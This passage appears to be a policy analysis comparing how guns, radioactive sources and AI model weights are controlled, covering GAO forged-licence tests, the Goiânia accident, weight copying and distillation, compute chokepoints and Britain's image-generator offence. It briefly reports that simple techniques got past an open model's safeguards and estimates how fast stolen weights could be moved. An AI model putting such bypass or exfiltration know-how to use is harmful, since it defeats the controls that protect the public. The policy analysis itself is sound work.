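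The ruling is fairly narrow. The challengers had attacked the whole rule at once, so the Court only had to find that it was lawful for some products, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains. Kits that need special tools or expertise may fall outside the rule, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. A seller could test the rule's limits by offering kits that leave more of the work to the buyer.

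A person with a 3D printer can make a gun's frame without buying one from a seller. They download a design file, print the frame in plastic and buy the metal parts separately. In 2020 designers released the FGC-9, a gun meant for countries with strict gun laws. A person can build it without any part that European law regulates. For the frame, the only transfer is of the file, and American courts are still deciding how far free speech law protects it.

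A possession rule still covers the finished gun. New York makes it a crime, with a few exceptions, to have a gun without a serial number, so prosecutors don't have to prove who made it or where the parts came from. But no record of the gun exists, so the police usually find it only when they stop or arrest the owner for something else.

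## How are radioactive sources controlled, and how did the controls fail?

A radioactive source is a small amount of radioactive material, usually sealed in a metal capsule. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, and industry uses them to sterilise instruments, inspect welds and look for oil. The American government keeps a national register of large sources, with a serial number and a licensed holder for each, although American law forbids such a register for ordinary guns.

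Governments mainly fear a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The radiation would probably kill few people or none, but the contamination could close part of a city for years. Nobody is known to have set off a dirty bomb.

### Five categories and a voluntary code

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear body, ranks sources by the harm they could do to someone who handled or stood near them without shielding. For each radioactive material, experts have set an amount, *D*, that is just enough to cause permanent injury. A source's category depends on the amount of material it contains divided by *D*.

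| Category | Amount, as a multiple of *D* | Danger without shielding | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour | Blood irradiators, some cancer-treatment machines |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Possibly fatal within hours to days | Weld inspection |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Permanent injury after some hours; death unlikely | Some oil-exploration tools |
| 4 and 5 | Below 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | Many small gauges |

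The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same scale, according to its *Categories of radiation sources*. The scale covers only injury from radiation. The IAEA's Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, in the version member states considered in 2003, acknowledges that the scale doesn't fully reflect what an accident or attack could do.

The IAEA's board approved the Code in September 2003. It covers sources in categories 1 to 3 and recommends that every country license sources, keep a national register of at least those in categories 1 and 2, and plan for sources that nobody needs any more. It isn't legally binding, but the IAEA says 153 states have written to support it. Separate guidance, last revised in 2012, covers exports of category 1 and 2 sources. The exporting country should check that the buyer is licensed and, for category 1, get the importing country's consent before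 the source leaves.

### One hospital source, from licence to disposal

According to NRC (2026), the NRC has about 2,700 active licences, and the 40 states that have taken over most of the work regulate about 20,000 licensees. Most are specific licences, which an official grants to a named applicant for stated materials, amounts and uses. A general licence comes from the regulation itself and covers anyone who meets its conditions, such as a factory with a certain kind of fixed gauge. In May 2026 the NRC proposed general licences for portable gauges and some diagnostic equipment. Users would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the rules.

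Suppose a hospital wants a caesium irradiator to treat donated blood. The radiation disables white blood cells that can kill some transfusion patients. The machine falls in one of the top two categories, so the hospital needs a specific licence. It must name the person in charge of radiation safety and show where the machine will stand. If the regulator doesn't know the hospital, an official visits before deciding and reviews the planned security.

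Before shipping the irradiator, the manufacturer must confirm the hospital's licence with the regulator, directly or through an online system, rather than rely on the hospital's paperwork. NRC officials have said they can't fully automate this check, because a computer would have to work out how much more material each licence holder is allowed to have.

The manufacturer also gives the source a unique serial number. When the irradiator leaves the factory, the manufacturer reports the shipment to the National Source Tracking System by the end of the next business day, and the hospital reports its arrival by the same deadline. Under NRC (2006), the hospital must compare its stock with the system's records once a year. This comparison works because a thief can't copy a capsule the way they could copy a file.

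Security rules that the NRC consolidated in 2013 apply as long as the hospital has the source. Staff need a background investigation, with fingerprints and an FBI check, before they can be alone with it. The hospital must be able to detect a break-in at any hour and must brief the local police every year on the building's layout. NRC or state inspectors visit to check all this.

When the hospital no longer needs the irradiator, it can return the machine to the manufacturer, send it to a licensed disposal site or ask a federal programme to collect it. The tracking system records each of these transfers. But the hospital may put off paying to dispose of a machine that no longer brings in money. In 2023 GAO urged the NRC to consider time limits or fees for keeping disused sources.

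### The clinic that left its source behind

A disused source caused the best-known disaster. Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises and left a caesium treatment machine in the old building. The clinic didn't tell the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. The old building was partly demolished and left open.

In September 1987 two men looking for scrap took part of the machine home, damaged the capsule and sold the pieces to a scrapyard. The caesium powder inside glowed blue in the dark. The yard's owner showed it to friends and relatives, and some of them took grains home or rubbed them on their skin. People fell ill within days, but doctors at first suspected food poisoning or a tropical disease. About two weeks passed before the owner's wife took the remains to a clinic and a physicist identified them.

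Four people died within weeks, including a six-year-old girl. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 with contamination on or in their bodies, according to the IAEA's 1988 report on the accident. Eighty-five houses were significantly contaminated, and workers demolished seven.

Nobody in Goiânia meant any harm, so neither a possession offence nor a use rule would have deterred them. The clinic had a licence and a duty to report the move, but for nearly two years no official noticed that it had not done so. A register with yearly checks is designed to catch this kind of failure, if somebody follows up on missing reports.

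### Sources in scrap, trade and transit

Between 1993 and the end of 2025, governments reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA in which radioactive material was outside official control, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The IAEA judged that 3,147 of them, or 68%, had no likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Another 359, or nearly 8% according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), had a confirmed or likely link. There was too little evidence to determine whether the remaining 1,120 were linked.

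Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything, according to an IAEA statement republished by Energy Jobline (2026), so the total depends heavily on which governments report. Confirmed trafficking is rare and mostly opportunistic, by people who hope to sell a small amount (Nuclear Engineering International).

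Many sources turn up in scrap metal. In January 1984 a truck carrying steel bars set off a radiation alarm at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, because foundries in Mexico had melted down scrap containing cobalt from a disused cancer-treatment machine. In October 2023, police in Houston with federally funded detectors found four discarded sources in a scrapyard. Contaminated goods and scrap still appear in the IAEA's reports for 2025.

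The other weak point is transport, where more than half of the reported thefts took place. The American tracking system records when a source leaves and arrives, but not where it is in between.

### Three undercover investigations

GAO has also tested whether a stranger could get a source by applying for a licence. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the first of these investigations. GAO set up two companies that existed only on paper and sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to a state regulator. Four weeks later, the NRC mailed one company a genuine licence without visiting it. The state's examiner said she would visit the office, so the investigators withdrew their application because they had no office.

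They then altered the NRC licence to remove the limit on how much radioactive material the company could have. Two suppliers accepted it and agreed to ship machines containing enough material to reach category 3. A representative of one supplier said his company didn't check customers' licences with the NRC.

The NRC suspended licensing while it looked for a remedy, then required new applicants to accept a visit or attend a meeting. It also played down the danger, arguing that a dirty bomb made from these machines would expose people to about as much radiation as a CT scan (NRC, 2007).

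For its second investigation, described in *Nuclear Security* (2016), GAO rented empty premises for three fictitious companies. Officials who visited two of them questioned the investigators and refused a licence. At the third, an official accepted the investigators' assurances and issued one. GAO altered that licence too, and sellers agreed to supply amounts that would together have reached category 2. The NRC retrained examiners and wrote to the 37 states that issued licences at the time. In 2019 it began requiring visits to all unknown applicants. But in 2017 its staff had advised against requiring sellers to verify category 3 licences, because they thought the risk was too small to justify the cost.

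GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a third investigation, in which investigators forged licences and used them to order category 3 sources without applying to any regulator. Two American suppliers shipped the material. The investigators refused the packages on delivery, so the sources never left the control of the shipper or the supplier.

A third supplier, based abroad, contacted the state regulator before selling. American rules didn't require this, and the supplier stood to lose the sale. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI, and GAO gave up on the purchase.

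### Why a copy of the licence was not enough

Under the current regulation, sellers of category 3 sources may check that a buyer is licensed by reading a copy of the licence or by accepting the buyer's own written statement that it has one (eCFR). Either way, the seller relies on the buyer for proof.

A licensing system depends on an official deciding who may have a source and a seller deciding whether to hand one over. If the seller never asks the official, the sale doesn't depend on the official's decision. The NRC's main improvements after 2007 and 2016 made it harder to get a genuine licence, which does nothing to stop a buyer with a forged one. Such a buyer also escapes inspection, because the regulator doesn't know the company exists. The national tracking system leaves out category 3 sources, so nobody would notice that one had gone to an unknown address.

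The same weakness appeared in the plague case of 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris used a laboratory's registration number and was caught because the supplier became suspicious. Some sellers will make checks that the law doesn't require, but they gain nothing by doing so. GAO approached too few suppliers to show how many would.

The NRC agreed in principle that sellers should verify category 3 licences. In 2022 it could have ordered them to start at once, but it thought the danger too small for an emergency order, so its staff drafted an ordinary rule instead. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on the rule, with one seat vacant, and the NRC dropped it the following month. Two years later, according to GAO, the NRC had taken no further action and had postponed work on harder-to-forge licences, which it expected to finish in early 2027.

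The NRC and GAO disagree largely about which harms to count. When the NRC sets security rules, it considers deaths and injuries from radiation, which are unlikely even with a large dirty bomb. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) argues that it should also count evacuation, clean-up and lost business. Sandia National Laboratories has estimated the damage from a single attack at $24 billion to $30 billion. Tracking category 3 sources and putting all their licences in one database would cost about $27 million over ten years. On those figures, the scheme would pay for itself if it cut the chance of an attack in that decade by about 0.1 percentage points.

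The NRC replies that GAO looks at how bad an attack would be and neglects how likely it is. Nobody knows the chance of an attack with a category 3 source, but if it is already below one in a thousand per decade, tracking can't prevent enough harm to cover its cost. A phone call to the regulator would presumably cost much less than full tracking, so the case for requiring a call is stronger.

In April 2026 the NRC proposed loosening the rules for the top two categories of radioactive material, which cover about 80,000 quantities. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would end weekly checks that category 2 sources are still there and the background investigations repeated every ten years. It would also let holders train staff and brief the police every three years instead of annually. The final version is due on 31 March 2027,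 according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

The NRC has some evidence for these changes. No repeat investigation has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement began in 2013. The NRC also argues that workers who use a device every day would soon notice if it disappeared. That is reasonable for devices at a busy weld-inspection firm, but less so for a source that sits unused in a storeroom. The weekly check was meant to limit how long a theft by an employee could go unnoticed, and the Department of Homeland Security considers trusted employees the most likely attackers. In 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three devices from his employer, intending to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff.

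### Replacing the source

Many hospitals can treat blood with an X-ray machine instead of a radioactive source. The machine produces radiation only when switched on, so a thief would gain nothing dangerous by stealing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, runs a voluntary program that helps hospitals and universities pay to replace their caesium irradiators. In 2018 Congress set a goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators from the United States by 2027.

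The programme's estimated cost for the ten years to 2025 is $213 million, according to GAO, but that is a poor measure of progress because it doesn't show how many irradiators are left. American hospitals and laboratories had more than a thousand caesium irradiators of all kinds in the late 2000s. France and Norway, which started with far fewer, have replaced all their caesium blood irradiators.

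Radioactive sources are harder to replace where the alternatives work less well. Oil-exploration crews and weld inspectors often work at remote sites, where a small capsule that needs no electricity is hard to match. Unwanted sources also need a place to go, and a separate federal programme has spent about $394 million since 2014 collecting them.

Removing a source can also cause an accident. In May 2019 contractors removing an irradiator from a University of Washington research building in Seattle accidentally breached its caesium-137 capsule. The amount that leaked would have ranked only in category 4, but the accident closed the building until April 2021 and disrupted more than 80 research programmes. It cost $156 million, nearly three quarters of what the whole replacement programme cost in ten years. Leaving the irradiator in place would have avoided the accident, but someone would have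 had to guard it for generations, because caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity.

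## Which features made those controls enforceable, and do model weights have them?

Large radioactive sources are among the easier dangerous goods to control because few companies make them, alarms can detect them, and someone planning a dirty bomb has few substitutes. Household chemicals have almost none of these advantages. The table compares the four kinds of goods on features like these. Where nobody publishes a count, the entry is a rough judgement.

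| Feature | Explosives (US) | Precursors | Guns (US) | Large radioactive sources (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Few makers, licensed dealers | Countless shops for bomb ingredients; few factories for some drug ingredients | Tens of thousands of dealers, plus private owners who sell | A handful of makers |
| Lawful holders | Thousands of firms and permit holders | Much of the public | Tens of millions | A small part of about 23,000 radioactive-material licensees |
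| Ease of detection | Fair, if the product has a marker | Poor | Fair at close range | Good, unless shielded |
| Does use destroy it? | Yes | Yes | No | No, but it slowly decays |
| Substitutes for lawful users | Good for some blasting work | Often good | Varies | Good for treating blood, poor for work at remote sites |
| Substitutes for offenders | Good | Often good | Fair, including home-made guns | Poor |
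| Can a seller verify a buyer? | Yes, by permit | Yes where licences exist; harder if the buyer claims to be a business | Dealers can; private sellers usually don't | Yes for categories 1 and 2; often only a copy of the licence for category 3 |

One feature that makes a material easier to control is seldom enough. Category 3 radioactive sources have few suppliers, but that did not help when the suppliers accepted forged licences. American dealers can check who buys dynamite, but most bombers use something else.

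Frontier weights that a developer has kept private have several of the features in the table that made controls enforceable. Few companies make them, few parties hold them, and the developer can vet anyone who will receive a copy. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can hold them and there is no buyer to check. Weights are also digital files, unlike everything in the table.

### Copying, recall and detection

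A weekly stock check can reveal a theft of dynamite but not a theft of weights, because copying them leaves the original file in place. The developer has to detect the copying through access logs or unusual outgoing traffic, which is why laboratory security standards emphasize both.

Copying also undermines buybacks and freezes. A buyback takes a gun away from its owner, but someone who hands in a disk of weights may have kept another copy, and no inspector can prove otherwise. Unlike the 1986 freeze on machine guns, a freeze on weights would not make them scarce, because any holder could supply everyone else with identical copies at almost no cost.

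Recalling published weights is even harder. Canadian officials knew where many of the banned guns were, but nobody has comparable information about who has copies of the weights, because downloaders can pass them on privately.

Weights have no smell, metal or radiation to detect, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. Software can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing one weight produces a different hash. To recognise an altered copy, an investigator has to compare its weights or outputs with the original's, which requires the file or access to the running model. A developer could make a slightly different version for each licensed recipient, much as explosives makers can add identifying markers called taggants. Like a taggant, the mark in a leaked copy would identify only the last recorded holder, and further training could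 remove it.

Model weights aren't consumed by use, and one file can run on many computers at once. But a copy loses its advantage as newer models come out. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best score by an average of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at that pace, though Epoch AI's direct measure of the lag was four months. Someone who stole the best closed model would therefore be ahead of people using free downloads for perhaps four to seven months.

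How much that matters depends on the harm. Software companies fix the flaws that a hacking model exploits, so an old model gradually finds fewer targets. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, that help remains just as useful after a better model comes out.

### Moving and running a trillion parameters

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A line carrying 10⁹ bits a second (one gigabit) could transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes. A thief who used only 1% of the line to avoid notice would need a little over nine days.

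Running a one-terabyte model at full speed takes about a terabyte of fast memory. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but the selection changes from one token to the next, so the computer has to keep all of them ready. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. At one byte each, the computer must read 55 gigabytes for every token. A fast consumer drive reads about seven gigabytes a second, so each token would take roughly eight seconds and a 1,000-token answer more than two hours. Data-centre chips have memory about a thousand times faster. A one-terabyte model needs at least six of Nvidia's B200 chips, which hold 192 gigabytes each, or 32 of its RTX 5090 gaming cards, which hold 32 gigabytes each, plus some extra memory for the calculation itself.

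Compression makes model weights easier to transfer and run. Amazon publishes Ergo at three levels of precision, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory page. The file is 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1.17 terabytes at eight bits and 626 gigabytes at four. The smallest version can be sent over a one-gigabit line in under an hour and a half and fits on four B200 chips. Even at four bits, though, a gaming card can hold only about 60 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models have also grown. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, was almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

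Small models trained on a large model's answers lower the requirements much further. DeepSeek used answers from R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total, to train smaller models that the Chinese company Alibaba had already published. The scores come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The file sizes assume four bits per weight.

| Model | File size | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (school competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
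|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model fits on one gaming card and loses less than ten points on any test. The smallest model would fit on a phone. It still solves most of the MATH problems but does little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. So shrinking a model this much can preserve some narrow skills but not broad knowledge. Regulators would need to know whether a dangerous ability is more like a narrow skill or broad knowledge, and they can't learn that from mathematics tests.

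### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI's average lag of four months for 2026 is slightly longer than the three months it measured in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka also calculated the lag on the day each model's weights came out. There was no steady trend, with lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

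*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models have caught up with the first leading closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. This trend is based on only three eras, and the analysts chose a different set of tests for each. They say they still prefer the closed Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

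Private tests again suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

The same performance takes longer to reach a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI put that lag at six to 12 months for a single gaming card costing under $2,500. It warned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Epoch AI's list of research on open models has no newer estimate of this lag, so it is unclear whether the figure holds for the long, many-step tasks that frontier models now do. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark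 score drops by a factor of five to ten each year.

Hacking shows what a lag of this length means for a control. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but AISI and Epoch AI have also found lags of several months in hacking ability.

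Nobody had to steal Anthropic's weights for this to happen, because another developer trained its own model. Defenders had a head start of only about five months. Even a perfectly enforced control on one company's weights works only until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

### Retraining and distillation as home manufacture

People who couldn't buy dynamite sometimes made their own explosives. Likewise, someone who can't get a model's weights can train a similar model from scratch or distil one by training it on the original's answers. If a law controls weights but leaves hosted access open, distillation is the obvious workaround, because customers still receive the answers it requires.

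Distilling a model doesn't take many of its answers. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens are enough for DeepSeek-R1. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10²⁰, operations. That is about one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1 itself. A rented server with eight data-centre chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about three days.

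The calculation leaves out the distiller's starting model. Alibaba used thousands of times more computing to train it and then published the weights. A capable open-weight model is therefore a kind of precursor, and copies of this one are already on many hard drives. Researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere made s1-32B from it in January 2025, using only 1,000 worked examples written partly with a Google model. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's original scores 47% on GPQA and s1-32B scores 59.6%.

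Companies do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. A seller of hosted access can check who a customer is much more easily than whether the customer is training a competing model on the answers.

Distillation has limits. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the full range of the original's abilities. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and strong reasoning usually requires further training by trial and error. Developers can also keep their best models private, so outsiders cannot distil them. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

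Home manufacture is in one respect a worse problem for weights than for explosives, because once one person has distilled a model successfully, everyone else can copy the result. Every bomber who makes explosives needs the ingredients and some skill, and may be injured in the attempt.

Retraining from scratch is far beyond an individual today. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing required, training Kimi K2.5 would take the same eight-chip server about 57 years. But Epoch AI also estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. After three years at that rate, the requirement would be 216 times smaller, and the server would need a little over three months. The decline would probably be slower for a small developer, because Epoch AI derived the rate from frontier models and notes that some innovations save more in large training runs than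 in small ones. Someone also has to discover the better methods, and MiniMax and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs.

### Where are the remaining chokepoints?

Four groups still stand between a frontier model and the people who might misuse it. Their hold depends heavily on the model's size.

| Chokepoint | Trillion-parameter model | Model that fits on a gaming card |
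|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strong until they publish, then almost none | Weak, because many groups can make one |
| Large chip clusters | Strong for training, weak for running | Weak if a good starting model is already public |
| Cloud firms | Moderate, since many users have to rent | Very weak |
| Download sites | Moderate for casual users, weak for determined ones | Weak |

Developers are the strongest chokepoint because at first they have the only copies, and few companies can afford to compete with them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But a control on the richest developers doesn't cover developers a few months behind them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet Zhipu later published GLM-5.3. Far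 more organisations make small models. Epoch AI's data on models for gaming graphics cards include at least 15, among them universities and a phone manufacturer.

Chip clusters are easier to find than files because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. The gap between the largest clusters and the rest is also widening. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months. Supervising such sites could reveal who is training the next frontier model, but would reveal little about who is running the previous one, since that takes only a single server.

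Most people who want to use a very large model will rent hardware from a cloud firm or pay a company that hosts the model. One hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Restrictions on hosting could therefore affect a lot of ordinary use, but a serious attacker could buy a server or rent one abroad. The attacker may also pay very little to use the model. AISI calculated that, at DeepSeek's advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack with V4-Pro would cost $1.19, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

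Download sites are the weakest of the four. If a site refuses to host a terabyte file, the file becomes inconvenient to get, and many people will give up. Others can use file-sharing software, and a distilled model of 16 gigabytes fits on a cheap memory stick.

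## Could a law against possessing model weights be enforced?

A government could ban the public from possessing the weights of certain models, and the police would then have to find copies on private computers. Or it could let a few known companies hold the weights and impose custody duties on them, which inspectors can check by visiting. Britain has passed a law of the first kind, and three American states have passed laws closer to the second.

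### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Some offenders make sexual images of children with AI, often by taking an ordinary image model and training it further on abuse images or on photographs of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. Its report, *Harm without limits* (2026), also describes one dark-web forum that offered 202 specialised models. British law already made it a crime to make or possess the images, but not to possess a model adapted to make them.

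Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or to help create them. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The offence therefore covers the weights file of such a model and also a website that runs the model for customers, which a law limited to files would miss. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Company directors who consent to the offence are also guilty, and the offence applies to what British citizens and companies do abroad.

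A person charged with possession has a defence if they can prove that someone sent them the generator unasked and that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. They also have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had. The Act also protects the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people who are preventing or investigating crime. Ministers can authorise other organisations to hold generators for testing, according to the government's *Child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026).

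These defences leave a gap for someone who downloads a large bundle of models and later discovers that one of them is illegal. They asked for the bundle, so they may not be able to use the first defence, and the second no longer helps once they know about the illegal model. The Act gives them no set time to delete the file. Like Tomas Foral, the student who kept old anthrax samples in a freezer, they would depend on a prosecutor's discretion.

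Internet companies are exempt when they only carry the data or store it briefly on its way to someone else. A company that stores users' files is exempt if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the generator promptly once it finds out. The definition covers any service available over the internet, so it should include a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. The site doesn't have to inspect every upload, but it would lose the exemption if it ignored a report that a user had uploaded a generator.

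Section 72 is probably not in force yet. It takes effect only when the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State makes regulations, and the official online text still labelled it "prospective" on 25 August 2026. The first regulations brought only some parts of the Act into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* listed four more sections that had started, but not section 72. So there are no prosecutions under it. Scotland and Northern Ireland have almost identical offences, and their own governments decide when those begin.

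Other laws on such tools mostly regulate supply. Another section of the British Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for faking intimate images, and the Home Office issued police guidance on it in October. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has barred companies from putting AI systems on its market without adequate safeguards against producing fake intimate images or child abuse images (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). EU governments and the European Parliament are negotiating a possession offence like Britain's. The United States has no federal equivalent, and one district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made abuse images.

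### Why the test doesn't carry over to general-purpose models

The British offence depends on what a thing was made or adapted for, whatever else it can do. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron pointed out that people had used the open image model Stable Diffusion to make abuse images, and that Stanford researchers had found such images in its training data (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). But Stable Diffusion was made for general use, so possessing an ordinary copy is presumably still lawful.

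Lord Clement-Jones complained that the Crime and Policing Bill "remains silent on general-purpose models" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). He supported an amendment that would have required companies to assess whether their models could produce abuse images (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*). The government preferred to permit such tests, but the Internet Watch Foundation objected that permitting them "is not the same as requiring them" (*AI-generated child sexual abuse*).

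The purpose test works for these image models partly because of how offenders adapt them. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small add-on file. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, the add-on might store two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, whose product is the change to the weights. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The illegal part is therefore often a separate file with no lawful use, and its name or the captions left in it may reveal its purpose, though offenders can remove those labels.

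The hacking ability of a model like GLM-5.3 is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. The model uses the same skills to find a flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, and many of the same skills to write ordinary software. A ban on models made for hacking would not cover GLM-5.3, and extending the ban to all models capable of hacking would also cover people who downloaded GLM-5.3 to build a website.

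A government could publish a list of banned models, but it would have to keep adding altered and distilled versions, much as drug regulators have to keep adding designer precursors. It could instead ban any model that scores above a threshold on a hacking test, but few people who download a model could run the test. A limit based on the computing used in training is easier to state, but small models distilled from a large one would fall below it.

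### What other laws on files require

Possessing certain files is already an offence, but when the files have lawful uses, the offence usually requires more than possession. Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, covers hacking tools "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, and requires an intent to commit such a crime. Its drafters rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use, but thought that an offence limited to tools made exclusively for crime would be too hard to prove. Authorised security testing is not an offence, and countries can opt out of criminalising possession.

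Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to obtain any program or data intending to use it for a computer crime or to supply it for one, even if it wasn't designed for crime. Security researchers and criminals use much of the same software, so the law distinguishes them by intent.

| British offence | What the file must be | What the holder must have known or intended | Maximum sentence |
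|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing an abuse image | An indecent image of a child | Holder can prove they hadn't seen it and had no cause to suspect | 5 years |
| Possessing an image generator (section 72) | Made or adapted to create abuse images | Holder can prove they didn't know and had no cause to suspect | 5 years |
| Possessing terrorist information | Of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist | Holder knew the kind of information; reasonable excuse is a defence | 15 years |
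| Obtaining a hacking tool (section 3A) | Any program or data | Intent to commit a computer crime, or to supply the tool for one | 2 years |

The terrorism offence is the closest to a ban on dangerous knowledge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited it in 2009 to information that by its nature is designed to give practical help to terrorists. A train timetable doesn't qualify, even if a bomber uses it. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside the offence for the same reason, but bomb-making instructions it generated could fall within it.

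Laws that require proof of intent protect people who possess something without meaning harm, but they lead to few prosecutions. Courts in England and Wales dealt with only about 45 prosecutions under the whole Computer Misuse Act in 2020. The difficulty of proving intent is not the only reason for the low number, since many hackers work from abroad.

### How the police find forbidden files

British police arrest far more people over abuse images. The National Crime Agency has put arrests for online child sexual abuse at about 800 a month, or 9,600 a year. The government estimates that up to 840,000 people in Britain have a sexual interest in children. If each arrest is of a different person, the police arrest just over 1% of that number each year. Many of the 840,000 have presumably never had an illegal image, so the police catch a larger share of the people who hold such images, but nobody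 knows how much larger.

Many of these cases begin with an internet company comparing the hash of each uploaded image with the hashes of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation's list has more than three million hashes. Some companies also search for images that aren't on a list. British rules now require certain platforms to register with the National Crime Agency and report what they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act rules*. Because offenders send images through companies that can check them, the police get leads without searching anyone's home.

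The new Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse images. A scan takes about 15 seconds and compares the files with a police database of known material, so it doesn't detect new images. In voluntary trials, about one traveller in five refused. Officers got useful intelligence from 70% of the 44 devices they examined, but they presumably didn't choose the travellers at random. The factsheet doesn't describe any scan for models.

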